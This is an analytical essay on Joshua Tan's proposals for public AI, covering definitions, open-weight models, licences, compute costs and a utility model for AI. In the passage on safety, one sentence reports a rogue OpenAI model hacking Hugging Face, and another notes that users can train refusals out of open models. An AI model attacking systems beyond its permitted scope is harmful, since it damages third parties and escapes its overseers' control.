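# Joshua Tan's case for AI models and computing power as public infrastructure

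## What Tan means by public AI, and why he wants it

Public AI is AI that is open to everyone, accountable to the public and maintained as a lasting public good, with public bodies funding, providing or governing it. Its advocates compare it to roads, libraries and electricity. They are responding to an industry in which a few companies build the most capable systems, control the data centres that run them and set the terms for everyone else's use. Since 2023, several groups of researchers and policy specialists have argued for a public alternative, and Joshua Tan helped found one of the most active.

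Tan is a mathematician and computer scientist with a doctorate from Oxford, and a co-founder of Metagov, a laboratory for the design of institutions. In the summer of 2023, at a camp in California for builders of the decentralised web, he began discussing public AI with Nick Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project. Those talks led to the Public AI Network, which had more than 350 members two years later, according to Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025). The Ash Center's profile, *Joshua Tan*, lists him as a policy fellow at that Harvard centre for 2026–27 and as interim chief technology officer of Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI that began in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million. Its funders include the French government, several foundations, Google and Salesforce, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies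 and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Tan has written nearly all his work on public AI with others.

### Some terms

*Public AI*, a white paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, uses "foundation model" to mean a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, usually the more expensive stage, the model learns from very large amounts of data. This sets most of the values of its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. Post-training turns the pre-trained model into a useful and safer assistant. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and it costs money every time. Training and inference both need compute, meaning specialised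 chips and the data centres that house them. Engineers often measure compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, though its maker may keep the training data and methods secret. An open-source model, as Sieker and colleagues define it, also comes with its data, code and documentation. Tan and his co-authors think even this isn't enough, because most people have no way to run a large model.

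### How the definition loosened

The phrase "public AI" is slightly older than the network, which credits it to the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders. One economic argument in their essay *Build AI by the People, for the People* was that small firms, nonprofits and lone entrepreneurs could build on a state-funded language model.

Later that year, Tan and his colleagues Nicholas Vincent, David Bau and Sarah Schwettmann defined the phrase in a short paper, *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023). They used it for publicly accessible models "funded, provisioned, and governed by governments or other public bodies". To provision a model here means to keep it running and available. They imagined a national AI agency similar to a health service, library-like organisations where people could help themselves to a variety of models, or a public option, which is a publicly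 provided service offered alongside private ones. Their proposal included companies and nonprofits as contractors from the start, and they counted choosing vendors among the things governments are good at. A public service could even run on a privately developed model, as long as public bodies kept control.

A year later the white paper of the Public AI Network (2024), *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*, replaced this description of who does what with three features that a system must have:

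- **Public access:** everyone can use it, free or at cost.
- **Public accountability:** the public has ultimate control over its development.
- **Permanent public goods:** its funding and upkeep last, and nobody can later fence it off for private gain.

Economists use "public good" more strictly, to mean something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A file of model weights on an open website comes close to meeting this definition, but a running model does not, because each answer takes chip time that others then can't use.

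The white paper was already less firm about ownership than the 2023 definition. It argued that public ownership had been the simple solution in the past but might not be feasible everywhere, so philanthropic money, public-private partnerships and new kinds of company could serve as long as private funders gained no control. A footnote explains that the authors chose the word "public" to hold a coalition together and hoped it could be "vague but exciting".

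A group wrote the paper, so nothing in it can safely be attributed to Tan alone. The preferred citation names only the network, and the acknowledgements list eight collaborators, including Tan and Brandon Jackson of Metagov, Klein, Garcia, and B Cavello of the Aspen Institute. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), Klein's base at Harvard, credits "SJ Klein and colleagues", while UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism* podcast page calls it Metagov's paper.

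The latest definition comes from Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, a position paper for machine-learning researchers that was revised in 2026. The definition has four principles. Public support means paying for inference, deployment and post-training as well as pre-training. Public access means that the public can build and adapt competitive models as well as use them. Public governance means that "institutions accountable to the public" control the models, and these now include governments, national laboratories, universities and nonprofits. Private commitments are companies' promises of openness, safety and a degree of community control, whether voluntary or required by law. The paper adds that public AI "is not about replacing private labs".

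Private firms could always take part in public AI. The change since 2023 is that a university or nonprofit may now be the governing body, rather than only work for one. This fits the network's sister project, a nonprofit that runs public models for anyone to use. It also weakens the definition, because voters can remove a minister but not a foundation's board, and OpenAI too began as a nonprofit. The 2025 version of the position paper goes further by including close state control of private corporations, with China's AI programmes as the example, among approaches to building AI "in the public interest". State control of that kind gives citizens very little say, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own principle of public governance.

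Other writers define public AI differently. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, include utility-style regulation of private AI companies. Sieker and colleagues propose a "gradient of publicness" with six levels instead of a single boundary. It runs from commercial components that anyone may use, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, at the bottom to Spain's Alia, with public data, models and computers, at the top. A scale suits the actual projects better than the network's pass-or-fail test, because few of them would pass all three parts.

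### What the money would buy

The white paper sorts public investment into three kinds. "Horizontal platforms" are public options for the separate layers of an AI system, such as compute, data and models, so that a small firm or university doesn't have to buy each layer from a competitor. "Vertical platforms" are integrated public utilities that offer consumers a finished service, as ChatGPT does. (A public utility is generally a publicly or privately owned provider of an essential service that must serve everyone and whose prices or returns are regulated.) "New public goods" are tools the market neglects. The paper suggests an AI doctor, an AI tutor and an AI forecaster of very local weather.

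The authors also listed what existed in 2024, and the gaps are telling.

| Investment | Private examples | Public examples in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Amazon and Microsoft clouds | US National AI Research Resource; Empire AI in New York |
| Expert datasets | Scale AI | None |
| Foundation models | ChatGPT, Llama, Claude | Sweden's GPT-SW3, Falcon, Singapore's SEA-LION |
| Application marketplaces | OpenAI's GPTs, Salesforce | None |
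| Auditing | Undisclosed | UK AI Safety Institute |
| Complete services | OpenAI, Anthropic | None |
| AI doctor | None | None |

Public money had gone to the bottom of the stack, where researchers work, and had produced no app that an ordinary person would use. The authors expected shared compute, data and models to make a complete service much cheaper to start, and they thought it could earn revenue by competing on the open market. They also expected specialised projects to find wider uses later, as had happened with ARPANET, the American defence network that led to the internet, and with document-sharing work at CERN, the European physics laboratory, that led to the web.

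### Concentration, accountability and access

The white paper argues that leading AI companies tend to pull ahead because compute, data, legal compliance and specialist staff are expensive, and because a company with many users can learn from their feedback. It concludes that large models are prone to natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply a market more cheaply than several, usually because fixed costs are very high. Other businesses will build on these models, so a price rise or an outage at the supplier would affect all of them. The history of earlier platforms suggests that access will be cheap at first, and that prices will rise and service will worsen once customers find it hard to leave. The paper's examples include Apple's 30% charge in its App Store. A public option would give customers an alternative.

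The claim of natural monopoly is the weak step here. High fixed costs explain why there are few suppliers, but not why there should be only one, and the position paper acknowledges that OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all offered advanced models cheaply or for free. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint effort by "middle powers", countries with wealth and talent but no AI industry on the American or Chinese scale. It refers more carefully to "a few dominant U.S. and Chinese firms". But customers can be locked in without a monopoly. A hospital that has built its records system around one company's model will pay a lot to switch, even if four others are on sale. The white paper also recommends standards for moving data and swapping models, which might relieve much of the problem for far less money than a public model.

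Another argument for public AI is accountability. Developers decide what a model will refuse to do, which languages it handles well and how much testing it gets, and those choices affect people who had no part in them. Companies answer to investors. According to the white paper, few change course because the public objects, and some cut their AI ethics teams when money was tight. Regulators work from outside, know less than the companies and usually act after the harm is done. If the people making these decisions should be accountable to the public, at least some AI systems should belong to institutions that the public can overrule. The argument is strong, provided such institutions can be designed.

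The white paper's premise about access is that some capabilities matter so much for taking part in public life that everyone should have them. The market doesn't guarantee that. Free services can end, and Tan and colleagues give the example of Alibaba, which withdrew the free version of its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. Firms also have less reason to serve languages with few speakers well. AI Sweden, a national AI centre, trained GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and neighbouring languages. The white paper leaves each society to decide which capabilities are essential.

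However, access alone would not justify a public model, because a government that wanted every citizen to have an AI assistant could buy subscriptions, much as some governments pay private caterers for school meals. Tan and colleagues seem to recognize this, since they answer people who think the market is working by saying that "access is not governance". Accountability is therefore the main argument for a public model. Universal access to a highly capable system also creates a risk of misuse. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge this risk and would rather govern how a model is made than police how people use it, but they leave the method to future research.

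### What democratic control would consist of

Much depends on how the public would hold public AI accountable. The 2023 paper claims that public AI has "an enforceable form of democratic input built in", and suggests public hearings, learning from citizens' interactions with the system, "or just a plain vote". A vote can bind an agency, but chatbot companies already learn from their users' conversations, and that isn't generally considered democratic.

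According to the white paper, in countries with healthy democracies, a public regulator could oversee the developers, or public institutions could develop the AI themselves. The paper also mentions data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it comes from, and citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the population studies a question and makes recommendations. A company might even answer to such an assembly instead of its shareholders. People would have the right to contest automated decisions and to opt out.

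None of the three texts specifies which of these to use. They also leave large questions open, such as who votes when several countries share a model, whether an assembly could delay a release or only advise on it, and what happens when a majority wants something unsafe or unfair to a minority. A founding document can reasonably leave room for national differences, but "ultimate control" is part of the white paper's definition, and without a mechanism no one can tell whether a project qualifies. California has one of the few concrete designs. Its 2025 law on CalCompute, a public computing cluster, provides for a consortium of academics, labour organisations, technologists and public-interest advocates, according to Aspen Digital. This may work well enough, but it represents people through interest groups rather than by a vote.

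### Roads, libraries, the post, the BBC and the NHS

On its *About us* page, Public AI, the nonprofit that runs the models, describes AI as infrastructure "like highways, water, or electricity" and asks readers to imagine a BBC or public libraries for AI.

Roads are an example of shared infrastructure with many uses. The state pays once, and the whole economy benefits in ways no planner foresaw. But a frontier model is out of date within a year or so, while a road lasts for decades. *The government has no business in AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, predicts that a government model would be "obsolete before it was finished". Even if this forecast is wrong, a public model needs a permanent budget for replacements, which makes it more like running a railway than building a motorway.

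Libraries show that a rich society can give everyone free access to knowledge, with staff to help. But they buy most of their books from private publishers, so the comparison supports public hosting of models that others have made but offers little reason to train new ones. The postal service is the example of universal service, and the white paper cites the flat rate for letters that the United States introduced in 1851. Public postal services are most useful where private couriers will not deliver. AI services already reach anyone with an internet connection, so the postal argument becomes strong only if providers withdraw them or raise prices.

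The BBC is a closer comparison, because it is a public body that makes the product itself, competes with private rivals and works to a charter instead of a profit target. But another listener adds almost nothing to the cost of a broadcast, whereas every extra question to an AI model uses chips and power. Licence-fee payers also do not control the BBC's decisions, so it is a model of independence more than of the "ultimate control" that the white paper calls for. The National Health Service is a better guide on cost, though the white paper mentions it only in a footnote, for the principle of care that is free at the point of use. When a service is free to use but expensive to provide each time, somebody has to ration it, and the NHS does so partly through waiting lists.

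*Public AI infrastructure* (2025), a sympathetic article published by the World Economic Forum, raises the most awkward question about all these parallels. It first ran in the newsletter Futurepolis before the Paris AI summit. Governments, it notes, have usually built infrastructure to fill a gap that private companies left, whereas public AI would duplicate something that already works. The article likens this to the state laying a second railway network beside the first "instead of just subsidizing branch lines to remote places". The author also compares public AI to a chain of government supermarkets, concedes that this sounds crazy, and remains half persuaded.

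The objection applies most to a complete public rival to ChatGPT, which would duplicate an existing service. Models for Swedish or Tamil would fill gaps, as would medical tools that nobody else will build, and public compute for universities would open existing infrastructure to new users. The best defence of a public rival to ChatGPT is that the private service's owners are not accountable to its users. That makes a public alternative worth having, but only if it can meet the demand. Vincent and colleagues say perhaps the biggest risk is that public AI may become irrelevant if it cannot compete with private services. Early budgets were not encouraging. In February 2025, the European Union's reported budget for an open European model was $56 million, less than a tenth of what the French AI company Mistral had raised in one funding round.

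### Regulate or build

Many people who share Tan's worries would prefer regulation to public AI. A government can demand transparency, set safety standards and license developers without training a model, and the European Union's AI Act already does some of this. Vincent and colleagues also acknowledge that a public body offering an AI service may be liable for what goes wrong, and that a regulator does not face the same risk.

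Their main reply is that officials who build and run AI systems gain practical experience that they cannot get from supervising other people's, and that this makes them better regulators. Tan and colleagues add that rules can stop harmful conduct but do little to guarantee anyone access to a usable system. The white paper also argues that companies can leave. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld a new Llama model from the European Union.

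The point about access seems right, since no safety standard would have produced a good Swedish model. The argument from skill is a good reason for governments to employ AI engineers but only a partial reason to run a national AI service, because a state can also learn a great deal by testing models. The UK AI Safety Institute, the white paper's own example of a public auditor, built up technical staff without offering the public a chatbot.

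Tan's proposal also assumes that engineers will come to work on public AI. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) attacks a different proposal, from Vanderbilt University, but his complaint applies here. He says it is misguided to believe that governments can hire and keep leading AI specialists just by paying more, and he thinks the Vanderbilt writers do not understand how differently government and industry work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute points to Healthcare.gov, the American health-insurance website, whose launch failed after years of preparation.

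Tan and colleagues accept that concerns about inefficiency and talent are valid. They respond with public successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. These examples show that public bodies can manage hard engineering, but not that they can keep pace with a product that changes every few months. The 2026 version adds that governments need not take money from other priorities, but should attach better terms to what they already spend on buying AI.

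## Why openly released models are not enough

In the position paper *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan and colleagues support open release but argue that it will not do for AI what it did for software unless public institutions pay for the other things a model needs. They are responding to the idea that a government that wants its citizens to have good AI may not need to build any, because universities, hospitals and firms could use the advanced models whose weights several companies already give away. Tan and Vincent first posted the paper in July 2025 with Katherine Elkins of Kenyon College and Magnus Sahlgren of AI Sweden, and the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has eight authors.

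### From a file to a working assistant

Anyone can download Linux, the open-source operating system, run it on an ordinary computer, fix a bug and send the correction back for everyone else to use. Companies sponsored many open-source projects and employed many of the programmers, but copying and running the software cost almost nothing.

Tan and colleagues call weights on their own "inert", partly because a large model costs money at every stage. Pre-training takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and research grants sometimes pay for training but rarely for inference. Post-training depends on data and design choices that companies seldom publish. Users' questions and ratings could improve the next version, but they are scattered among the many organisations that run the model.

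The largest open models need powerful hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the Chinese company's leading open-weight model in the "3T" class, meaning roughly three trillion parameters. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion. It fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Few schools or households own such hardware. Smaller models are much easier to run. Meta's Muse Glimmer needs only a PC with a single graphics card, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

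"Inert" is too strong a word when someone only wants to use a model. Meta has already paid for both stages of training, and reports that the downloadable version fixed bugs and added features in a real iPhone app. The user still has to pay for inference and for the search tools, updates and technical support that a hosted service includes. The argument is much stronger for people who want to build the next model, or one for a language that Meta neglects, because the cost of training matters to them.

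### Lighthouses and libraries

In a footnote, Tan and colleagues describe frontier models as "impure public goods" because they are useful only with private goods such as compute and energy. They give the classic example of a lighthouse. Its beam helps every passing ship, and one ship's use takes nothing from another, but someone has to pay for the lamp, and shipowners have done so through charges called light dues. Tan and colleagues think AI could end up with a similar arrangement, in which case who collects the dues will affect how democratic access is.

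Their other example is an imaginary library whose books anyone may read and copy. The catalogue grows so large that ordinary readers can't find a book without hiring a private guide. The books are still free, but only people who can afford a guide can learn from them.

The library is the better comparison, since model weights are often free already and the charge is for a separate service. It also shows that the argument depends on how much competition there is among the guides. If one company employs them all, it controls the library. But if dozens of guides compete and charge little, most readers have no problem, and the city could give the poorest readers vouchers instead of running a guide service. So the idea of an impure public good shows that somebody must pay to run the models, but not that a public body should run them.

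Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that an open-source licence does not make a system usable by people who lack the data, computers and expertise to operate it. He adds that no AI system has yet formally met the international standard for "digital public goods", which are open software, data and content that serve development goals.

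### Licences, secrets and captured work

Even users with enough chips depend on the developer's terms. Tan and colleagues point out that the licence for Llama, Meta's earlier family of models, is restrictive and explicitly revocable, and that Meta could tighten the terms of future models or stop releasing them. The chipmaker NVIDIA's open-model licence is also "revocable", though it is described as "perpetual". If NVIDIA updates the terms because of legal requirements, users must accept the new ones or stop using the model.

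Lambert (2026) explains in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Muse Spark Open has tighter conditions. Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse", and a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement before deploying the model in products. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely use them as training data.

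The danger may be smaller in practice. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Meta has also loosened its terms. It used to forbid people to train other models on Llama's outputs, but has allowed it, with attribution, since Llama 3.1. However, a hospital or a ministry can't plan on breaking a licence and getting away with it, so legal doubt most affects the careful public institutions that Tan's group hopes to serve.

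Another complaint in the position paper is that the companies behind the most powerful open-weight models still mostly withhold details of their training data, compute budgets and testing. Without the data, outside researchers can't check whose writing a model was trained on, or whether its training data included the questions in the tests it later passed.

An open release also leaves out usage data, the record of what people ask and how they respond to the answers. Meta collects such data from its assistant, Instagram and Facebook, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. Meta values this data enough to offer developers a large discount if they let the company train on their prompts and the model's answers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on user feedback could help closed developers pull ahead. A public service could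 pool this data for everyone's benefit, as the position paper proposes, but many people might be more reluctant to share their conversations with a government than with Meta.

The 2026 version adds a concern about coding agents, AI tools that write and repair software. Tan and colleagues argue that these tools capture open-source developers' work as training material. Volunteers may believe they are building something shared while helping to improve closed products. Public AI would not stop this, because any company can read public code, but it could at least make sure that an open model benefits from the same work.

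### What the download figures show

The paper's main numerical evidence is monthly download figures, as of late January 2026, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

| Model | Developer | Use | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Meta | Generating text | 6 million |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a nonprofit | Research on text models | 900,000 |
| OLMo 3-7B | Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit | Generating text | 170,000 |
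| CLAP | LAION, a nonprofit | Matching sounds to descriptions | 14 million |

Tan and colleagues conclude that rich companies trained most of the strongest and most popular open models. They treat LAION as an exception that supports their case, because it had access to public supercomputers and storage. Its openCLIP models, which match images to text, relied on the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany and have more than 60 million downloads in total.

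Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts, while a single copy on a company's server can answer millions of questions. The count also misses everyone who reaches a model through a hosting service. CLAP usually works as a component inside other software, so its 14 million downloads don't mean it has more users than Llama. The figures may also come from different dates. The 2025 version gave the same numbers for Llama and Pythia as of late May 2025, so perhaps only the figure for OLMo, whose previous version had 29,000 downloads, is newer.

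The figures support the modest claim that developers download nonprofit text models much less often than Llama. LAION's record suggests that public computers can help produce a widely used component, but a competitive assistant is a far bigger and more expensive project.

Two other projects come closer to testing that. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, with support from France's national research centre. BLOOM showed that public machines could train a very large model, but it never became a popular assistant. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, now has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers, the equivalent of 10,000 chips running for six weeks. So far it has released many smaller models for reference. Tan and colleagues call their quality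 "unremarkable" compared with model families such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and value the project mainly as evidence that Europe can sustain an open commons. One of them receives funding through OpenEuroLLM, which makes the criticism more convincing.

### Meta's changes of mind

Tan and colleagues argue that access is not governance and that companies can withdraw what they offer. Both points answer the common view that the market already gives the public what it needs. As an example of withdrawal, the 2026 version cites a report that Llama 4 would be the last of its family, as Meta turned to closed models.

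Later events complicated the example. Meta launched the first Muse Spark as a closed model in spring 2026, which *Life After Llama* presents as a turn away from its open-weight strategy. But Meta released Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence in August and Muse Spark Open in October. It still releases open models but now keeps its best one, Muse Wonder, closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Five weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had called it quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

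These reversals support the authors' argument, because nobody outside Meta can plan for what it will decide next. But users did not depend on Meta alone. Anyone who had downloaded Llama still had it, and Chinese companies kept releasing better models. Lambert estimated in October that, without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

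Free models are therefore still available, and they would run out only if several companies stopped releasing them. The main change is that users outside China now rely on firms in China, over which they have even less influence than over Meta. For a European or Canadian government, this reliance is a stronger reason to want a public model than the end of Llama would have been.

### How far behind open models are

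Others accept that open models are weaker today but expect them to catch up. There is good evidence of progress since 2023. SemiAnalysis reports a combined score from four tests, with 100 as the best result of the period. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5.

Since then, open models have stayed close behind without catching up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on one index and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. On release day, the largest Llama 3.1 (2024) was 71 days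 behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Dborin's undated forecast, *Prediction*, had named 3 December 2026 as the date an open model would reach the frontier.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Even private tests miss any stronger models that companies have built but not yet released.

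Tan and colleagues do not predict which side will win. They say that more public investment is very unlikely to hurt and might prove critical. They dismiss the downside too easily, because the money has other uses and a lag of three to ten months is short for most public services. A tax office that needs to summarise letters can manage with last spring's best model. If companies keep releasing models this good, governments would often do better to run and adapt them than to train their own. Tan and colleagues argue more convincingly that this progress depends on the companies, which could stop releasing their models.

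### Renting from competing hosts

The remaining objection is that commercial hosting has solved the problem of inference. Meta says Muse Spark Open was available from seven hosting platforms on the day of its release. Prices can also be low. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million it produces, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Willison tried the model with a general command that works with any service sharing OpenAI's standard interface, so changing hosts may take little work.

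Tan and colleagues reply that most of these services are short-lived or depend on revocable terms. They want public AI to underwrite the hosting market, not replace it. Their reply is weak when several hosts run the same model, because users can switch if one closes. It is stronger when the licence gives the developer power over all the hosts at once, as Meta's revenue threshold may do for the larger ones.

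Competition also leaves some needs unmet, including those of people who speak small languages or can't pay even low prices. Most hosts return only a model's answers, but researchers who study how models work need to examine their internal calculations. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared American facility, lets them do this without buying their own chips. Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that if weights are open but compute is private, only the owners of the chips can audit the models. Lovén adds that running closed models on public compute gives control of access to whoever runs the facility.

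These gaps justify public spending on particular languages, research facilities and free access, including nonprofit services that run public models, but not a general subsidy for inference. The authors note that such a subsidy would benefit Meta and similar companies, since cheaper inference makes the products built on their models more valuable. They mean this to reassure the companies, but it may not reassure taxpayers.

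### Wide access and dangerous abilities

Tan and colleagues accept that open models are often less safe than closed ones. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, block requests and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it loses those controls, and a skilled user can often train away the model's refusals. Meta therefore gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and recommends that anyone who deploys the model add further safeguards.

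In 2023, Vincent and colleagues preferred to govern how developers make models, partly because a model on a private computer is hard to monitor. They listed misinformation, dangerous substances and the discovery of security flaws among the likely misuses. They also recognised that full transparency can conflict with safety, and suggested that public bodies might disclose more about some models than others.

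In their 2026 position paper, Tan and colleagues suggest that public funders could require developers to admit auditors and keep a record of each version of a model. They cite an audit scale from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, on which level 1 is limited outside testing, roughly today's practice, and level 4 would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty. They think public AI could make level 3 or 4 normal. Such audits would help a public body decide whether to release a model, but they could not control what people do with it afterwards.

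Cyberattacks illustrate the difficulty, because the skills that find and fix a security flaw also help to exploit it. Better training can't fully separate the two uses. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could cheaply turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Open-weight models also help defenders. BNN Bloomberg reported that when a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

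Capable attackers can already download GLM 5.3, so a public body would gain little safety by withholding a weaker model. But publishing the weights of a more capable public model would give every attacker new abilities that nobody could take back.

Wide access can still be compatible with safety if the public uses such a model through a hosted service. Everyone could use the ordinary assistant, while hospitals, banks and security researchers could apply for its cyber abilities. The operator would have to check identities and watch for abuse, which is the kind of monitoring Vincent and colleagues hoped to rely on less. People would also need legal protection against the state reading their questions. A public developer would then publish its weaker models and keep the weights of its strongest ones private, much as Meta does now, but it would differ from Meta in who makes that choice and whether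 the public can challenge it.

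## Running AI as a public utility

One way to give the public some power over a hosted AI service is to run it as a regulated utility, as many governments do with water and electricity. An appendix to *Airbus for AI* applies this idea to AI. Tan wrote the brief, published in August 2025, with Jackson, researcher Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge. It mainly proposes a joint AI company for middle powers, and each country would decide whether to make its own member of the company a utility. Tan and colleagues accept that existing utility models would need significant changes.

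### How a utility would set its prices

Conventional utilities generally make no direct profit on the water or power they deliver. They earn a permitted return on their pipes, wires and treatment plants, which together make up the regulated asset base. Each year the regulator works out how much money the utility may collect:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (permitted return × asset value)

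Depreciation spreads the purchase price of an asset over its useful life. Dividing the allowed revenue by expected sales gives the price.

For AI, Tan and colleagues would include computer clusters for pre-training and inference, research infrastructure, and large shared datasets in the asset base. In return, the utility would have to offer everyone an affordable inference API, a connection through which other software can use the model. They suggest that the utility might recover its costs within two or three years, because models go out of date quickly.

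The length of that period makes a large difference. In an illustrative example (the figures are not Tan's), a utility buys a cluster for $900 million, is allowed to earn 6% on it and spends $150 million a year to run it. Its customers use 500 trillion tokens a year.

| First year | Cluster written off over 3 years | Written off over 30 years, like a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $300 million | $30 million |
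| Return at 6% | $54 million | $54 million |
| Running costs | $150 million | $150 million |
| Allowed revenue | $504 million | $234 million |
| Price per million tokens | about $1.01 | about $0.47 |

The return shrinks as the cluster loses value, so the three-year bill falls to $486 million in the second year and $468 million in the third. Then the utility has to buy another cluster.

The price depends just as much on usage, because most of these costs stay the same whether the chips are busy or idle. At 250 trillion tokens, the first-year price doubles to about $2.02. When usage is low, a water company can charge more because households have no other supply. But an AI utility's customers could move to another host, which would raise the price for everyone who stayed and lead some of them to leave too.

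Tan and colleagues also suggest that regulators could make additions to the asset base conditional on independent audits or the release of open weights. Releasing the weights would help the public but make the pricing problem worse. A rival host could download the utility's model and sell it for less, because its customers would not be paying for the cluster that trained the model. Taxpayers would then have to fund the training, and users' bills could cover only the inference. This division may be sensible, but it is closer to a research grant plus a cheap hosting service than to an electricity company.

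### Owners and regulators

The brief describes three forms of ownership. The state can own and run the utility, as with many municipal water companies. Private investors can own it while a regulator limits their return, as with American electric and gas utilities. Or the state can keep the assets and pay a private operator according to its performance; the brief's example is British rail concessions. The Public AI Network's white paper accepted private money only if the funders gained no control. Investor ownership fits poorly with that condition, because shareholders still choose the managers even when a regulator limits their profits.

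A "National AI Utility Commission" in each country might supervise the utility. Tan and colleagues suggest it could compare each utility's cost per thousand tokens with that of similar utilities abroad and reward those with lower costs, although at first there would be no similar utilities to compare. It could require independent audits of bias, robustness and the risk of misuse, paid for by a small charge on revenue. Other companies could bid to provide particular services more cheaply or safely, and the utility would have to reinvest part of its earnings in public datasets, payments to cultural creators or civic uses. In exchange, the utility might receive preferential access to national data, cheap public power or faster permits.

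The authors admit several risks. The commission might come to serve the company it regulates, so they would rotate commissioners and publish all cost data. Steady profits might weaken the incentive to innovate, so they would leave some areas open to competition. The rules also depend on forecasts of demand, which they call "deeply uncertain" in AI.

Forecasting is the most serious of these problems, because the formula rewards a utility for buying more than it needs. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect. In the example, a second, unnecessary cluster would add $354 million to the first year's bill even if no one used it. An electricity company that builds too much can wait for demand to catch up, but the AI utility's chips would be outdated after three years.

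### Is there a natural monopoly?

Utilities usually face no competition because one set of pipes costs less than two. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) formally define a natural monopoly as a market in which one firm can produce the total output Q at a lower cost than two firms that split it into Q1 and Q2. That is, C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is the cost of producing a given output.

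Tan and colleagues believe that foundation models show the classic signs of a natural monopoly, since pre-training is very expensive and each further answer costs almost nothing. They are right about training, but a month earlier, in the position paper on open source, Tan and other co-authors had argued that inference was expensive enough to keep open models out of most people's reach. Having a single lab avoids the cost of a second training run, but that lab still has to buy more chips as it gains users.

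The brief also quotes *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 report by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk for the research organisation RAND, as concluding that "foundation models meet every textbook criterion for natural-monopoly regulation". It is unconfirmed whether the report contains or supports that sentence, so the argument should not rely on the quotation. An anonymous online outline of the report's first three chapters gives its tests but not its results. The tests are economies of scale, economies of scope (savings from making several products together), sunk costs, network effects and product homogeneity (rival products being much the same). The last test would be hard for models to meet because they differ in skill, language and price. The report also assessed the market in 2024, and Goldstein and Salib list it among the analyses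 that came before reasoning models and DeepSeek's cheap open models changed the industry.

Economists' views had already begun to shift. In 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead, Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* identified forces that pointed towards natural monopoly. By November 2024, according to a summary of Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they saw fierce competition. Prices barely covered the leading labs' variable costs, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They still expected fast-growing training costs to reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size could support, but they expected market growth to offset this.

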